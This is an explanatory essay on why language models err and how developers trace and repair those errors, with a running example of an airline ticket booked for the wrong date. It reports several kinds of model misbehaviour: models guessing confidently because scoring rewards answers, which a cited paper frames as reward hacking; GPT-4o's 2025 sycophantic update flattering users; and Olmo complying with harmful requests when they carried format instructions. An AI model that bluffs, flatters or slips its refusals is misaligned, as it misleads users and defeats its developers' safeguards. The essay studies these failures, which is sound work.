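Without a penalty for wrong answers, even guessing a random birthday has a better expected score than declining to answer. Adding a penalty can change how models rank, as it would for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model ranks higher by accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

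### The student in the exam

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank answer scores zero. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage this. Students also learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be useful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models are always in "test-taking" mode.

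The comparison explains the incentive well but is less accurate about how it leads to guessing. A student decides to bluff, but a habit of guessing can persist in models without any model deciding to guess or wanting a good mark, because developers tend to keep whichever version scores higher.

A student who learns that they will lose marks for wrong answers will leave more blanks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the same team's work in *Nature*, tested whether models do this too. The team gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how much credit they would get for a blank. As the credit rose, all four declined more questions. But under scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer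 nothing. Answering would raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above 75 per cent. Fewer than three-quarters of the answers were right, so the models had overestimated their chances.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming two causes of guessing, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering rather than declining, without separating them empirically. Both causes seem to have affected the four models here. Telling them how they would be scored changed how often they guessed, but it didn't give them an accurate sense of which guesses were good.

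A better marking scheme can help only if models have some information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they do, since larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Human ratings, like exam marks, can reward bluffing. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the tests would not remove this incentive. It may be one reason why OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training but less so after later training.

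*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a more pessimistic account, based on a 2024 proof that every language model must produce false output on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want such a system, but the reply is correct, and it shows that a model can avoid false statements without knowing everything. They point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can say so, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

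### Asking a model to check itself

The *Nature* paper also tested a simple form of self-checking. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it declined to answer. The published scores, which here come from runs where nobody told the models how wrong answers would count, allow the following shares to be worked out, give or take a point:

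| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right after checking | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. For Gemini, it cut wrong answers by 19 percentage points and right answers by 10. Discarding the same number of Gemini's answers at random would have cut wrong answers by only about 8 points and right answers by about 21. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore a useful warning sign, even if each answer sounds certain.

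Like voting, the check works only on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, though the right answer is 1. Two answers of 2 would have agreed and passed the check. Working through a problem again by a better method can correct such an error. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

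Errors are also easier to correct when the evidence comes from outside the system. An agent whose tool returns an error message has a sign that something went wrong, but a chatbot asked for someone's birthday may have only its own answers to compare with one another.

### Whether models are equally confident when wrong

In their January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders claimed that a language model will be "just as confident" when completely wrong as when right. Many answers still have this tone. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. DeepSeek's answer began "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", while Claude's named an investment fund. ChatGPT's answer included the caveat that the letters could stand for different things, but it presented an incorrect meaning as one of the most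 common.

Models can now sometimes tell when they are likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions without being told to, and it tended to decline those it was more likely to get wrong. When it was told to guess if unsure, its share of correct answers rose from 37 to 46 per cent. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27 per cent of the questions it had first declined, compared with 55 per cent of those it had chosen to answer.

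Models differ widely in this respect. Live in the Future gives results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't right. The rate was 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

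The claim is still a sound warning to anyone who sees a single answer from a model that rarely declines to answer. The airline's customer is in that position, because the ticket shows one date whether the model gave that date a probability of 99 per cent or 51.

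## Whether the cause can be found and the error repaired

After a customer complains about a ticket for 5 March, the airline will want to prevent the same error for other customers. Both what it should do and how sure it can be that the repair has worked depend on what caused the error.

### Repairing a routine, a person and a model

If a date routine swaps day and month, a programmer can enter 3 May, see 5 March come out, and follow the value through the program to the line that changes it. She corrects the line and adds a regression test, which will fail if someone later restores the old line. Because the routine treats every date alike, the correction also covers dates she never tried. Neither the correction nor the test protects against other faults, such as one involving time zones.

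If the travel agent from Leeds typed the day first out of habit, retraining will probably achieve little, because she already knows the American order. Retraining would suit a new agent who didn't know it. Replacing the Leeds agent with someone better might not help either. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they often supervise others while doing several things at once. A form that spells out the month would help her and all her colleagues. But Reason also lists change of any kind, in a plan or in the surroundings, as a powerful cause of errors, so the new form might cause some new errors at first.

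If the error came from the model's weights, its developer has at least five options:

| Repair | What the developer can be sure of | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Every request now includes the new instruction | Whether the model follows it each time |
| Add a filter | The same rule checks every output | Errors that the rule doesn't cover, and good outputs that it blocks |
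| Edit the weights | The model's answers to the questions tested afterwards | Its answers to related questions |
| Train the model further | Its success rate on the tests, within sampling error | Requests unlike the tests, and other behaviour |
| Restore an earlier version | The old weights are back | Errors that the old version already made |

Only the filter and the restored version come with a guarantee like the programmer's, and neither corrects what the model has learned.

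### Tracing an error to the training data

People who see model errors as a distinct kind of error say that nobody can trace a model error to particular training data, and that a repaired error may return. Recent research makes it possible to test both claims.

The simplest way to look for a source is to search the training text for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Olmo, a family of models whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes all its training data. One model's data contains 3.2 billion documents. The system sorts the text alphabetically in advance, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary, and tracing an answer of some 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

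The search finds only exact matches. The 2026 paper *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* found that renaming the variables in program code was enough to hide the true source of longer passages. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not establish a cause. A search for "03/05" would find an enormous number of pages, with no reason to blame any one of them for the wrong ticket.

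To establish whether a training document caused an error, a developer needs to know how the model would have behaved without it. Retraining the model once for each of 3.2 billion documents is infeasible, so researchers try to estimate each document's effect. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train a model slightly towards one of its own outputs, and slightly away from it, then check which training examples it predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones, but they still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". *DebugLM* (2026) notes that such estimates become unstable when a model is trained in several stages, and proposes training models to report their sources instead.

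Researchers have had more success with the later stages of training, which use much less data and are practical to repeat. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu sometimes replied, wrongly, that he didn't. The team traced this to examples that correct false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. There were only about 250 of these among the 940,000 examples in that stage of training, but the model had apparently learned from them to reject any question in that form.

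To test this explanation, the team retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and with added examples that accepted true claims. Removing the suspect examples or adding the new ones made the model reject fewer true claims, while it still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims. The test is close to what a programmer does when she changes a suspect line and runs the program again.

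Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study from a company that examines the inner workings of models, achieved a partial repair. One stage of Olmo 2's training used 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they came with an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then searched for training pairs with a similar difference. In the closest matches, the answer marked as better complied with a dubious request and the other refused. The team tried three repairs, retraining from the same starting point each time:

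| Repair | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects on the tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 closest matches | 63% | None |
| Swap which answer they mark as better | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove everything written by the worst four of the 20 models that produced the answers | 84% | None in mathematics |

Even the best repair left about a sixth of the harmful answers. According to Ai2 (2026), similar work on Olmo 3 also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

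The same approach mostly failed when researchers tried it on habits of Olmo 3, such as presenting both sides of every question. They gave the model a small-scale version of its assistant training, with about 25,000 examples. They then ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The ranking methods could find planted data, though; when half of a training set was bad financial advice, the best method found 97 per cent of it. The researchers' best guess is that the model had acquired most of the habits earlier, and that almost any assistant training brings them out.

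Developers can sometimes trace a habit to a few hundred training examples and confirm the cause by retraining, so the claim that nobody can trace an error to training data is too strong. But the wrong ticket may well be untraceable if the assistant learned to write the day first from millions of British documents whose dates are all correct.

### Following the steps inside the model

A developer can also look for the cause in the calculation that produced the answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), researchers tried to explain why models preferred a wrong token to the right one on four sets of test questions. They first measured how much each part of the request contributed to the choice. If that didn't explain the error, they mapped how the contributions passed through the model's layers. For a substantial share of the errors on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, neither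 method gave an explanation. The researchers think their maps, which added together the activity of many neurons, were too coarse.

People have usually had to interpret such maps by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this by having language models describe groups of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each tend to represent one thing. They found groups responsible for a small Llama model giving harmful advice in response to a trick prompt, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting those groups.

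Some errors have an understandable mechanism. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. When they suppressed the default artificially, the model answered that a man whose name was unfamiliar to it played chess. The same error could occur without interference when a name is familiar to a model but the requested fact about that person isn't.

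Finding the mechanism behind an error can also help researchers correct the answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model calculated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42. The researchers found a feature connected with multiplication and amplified it just before the step that had gone wrong, and the model gave the right answer, −41. However, they corrected only one calculation, by intervening while the model was running. A lasting repair would have to leave the model's other calculations intact.

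### Editing a single fact

To make a lasting change, researchers have tried rewriting the weights that seem to hold a fact. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, scrambled a model's representation of a subject, then restored the model's internal activity piece by piece to see which piece brought back the right answer. They altered the weights at that point. In their best-known example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

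They tested the method by replacing true facts with false ones in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. After an edit, the model always rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and it did so 96.4 per cent of the time when they reworded the question. The edits had little effect on similar subjects that they should have left alone, for which the model preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before.

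However, changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that visitors to it need to know some Italian. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues (2023) checked such consequences for 5,000 edits. They found that editing methods failed to change the model's other answers consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits can also interfere with one another. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli edited one fact after another, and the model lost earlier edits and other abilities, at first gradually and then abruptly.

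Editing a model might be a suitable way to correct a wrong height for Mount Bartle Frere. It is less clear what a developer would edit to stop a model from putting the day first in dates, since that isn't a fact about any one subject.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to repair GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, while hundreds of millions of people were using it. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

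The updated model praised users excessively, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. When someone asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. A trial with a small group of users also went well, because they liked the new answers. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

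Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the release was also a mistake in Reason's sense, because people followed a plan that relied on the wrong measurements.

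OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. It says this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's later explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the cause was a "personality bug".

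The rollback removed the April update, but the version that replaced it, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. In March he had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Returning to an even earlier version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these may not all have involved the March version.

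GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold, and by the autumn customers could choose a "friendly" personality. A programmer who fixes the date routine doesn't get such complaints, because users don't prefer the wrong date.

### An error that came back

OpenAI's models later developed a more harmless habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

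In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as training material helped it spread.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

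This supports the claim that a repaired error may return, though here it returned because the repair came too late for GPT-5.5, not because the repair failed. Software teams have the same problem when they fix one version of a program and then release another that they started before the fix. They can usually copy the corrected line into the other version, but OpenAI would have had to repeat part of the training. The episode also shows that tracing only the training documents can miss the cause, which here was a scoring rule.

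### Faulty fixes in ordinary software

Programmers' repairs are less dependable than the date routine suggests. Zuoning Yin, Ding Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes for faults found after release in Linux and three other large operating systems. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were wrong. Of the fixes for faults that depend on timing, like the Therac-25's, 39 per cent were wrong. Programmers who had never worked on the affected files made 27 per cent of the wrong fixes. If one fix in five is wrong, including fixes to earlier fixes, repairing 100 faults takes about 125 fixes.

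Engineers never find some faults. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults he studied in IBM's software would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average. If 10,000 customers ran such a program continuously, one of them would encounter a given fault of this kind about every six months, but an engineer who tried to reproduce the failure would probably see nothing.

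Repairs to programs and models can therefore both fail, but they differ mainly in how people can check them. A programmer can read the changed line and, if the surrounding code is simple enough, work out what it will do with every possible date. Someone who has retrained a model can only test it on a sample of requests and estimate how often it still goes wrong.

### Which parts can be patched

The airline's assistant combines ordinary code with a machine learning model. The code includes the booking form, the date routine and the wrapper that rejects doubtful bookings, and engineers can patch it as they would any other program. They can also replace one version of the model with another, as OpenAI did, and know exactly which weights are running.

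The prompt is text, so a developer can change it or change it back in a minute. But editing it is more like sending a memo to staff than changing code, because the model may follow an instruction in most conversations but not all.

Correcting the weights is more like training a person. It is done through examples, and the model may learn something broader than the developer intended, much as a child told off for interrupting might stop speaking up at all. Unlike a teacher, a developer can go back to the model as it was before a lesson and repeat the lesson with 250 examples left out. Nobody can do the same with the agent from Leeds to find out how she would fill in an American form if she had never seen a British one.

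The best repair for the wrong ticket is probably the one that Reason's advice suggests for people, which is to make the booking system accept only months written as words. It would then reject "03/05" whether the agent or the assistant entered it. The assistant could still write "March" when the customer said May, but it could no longer make that mistake just by putting the numbers in the wrong order.
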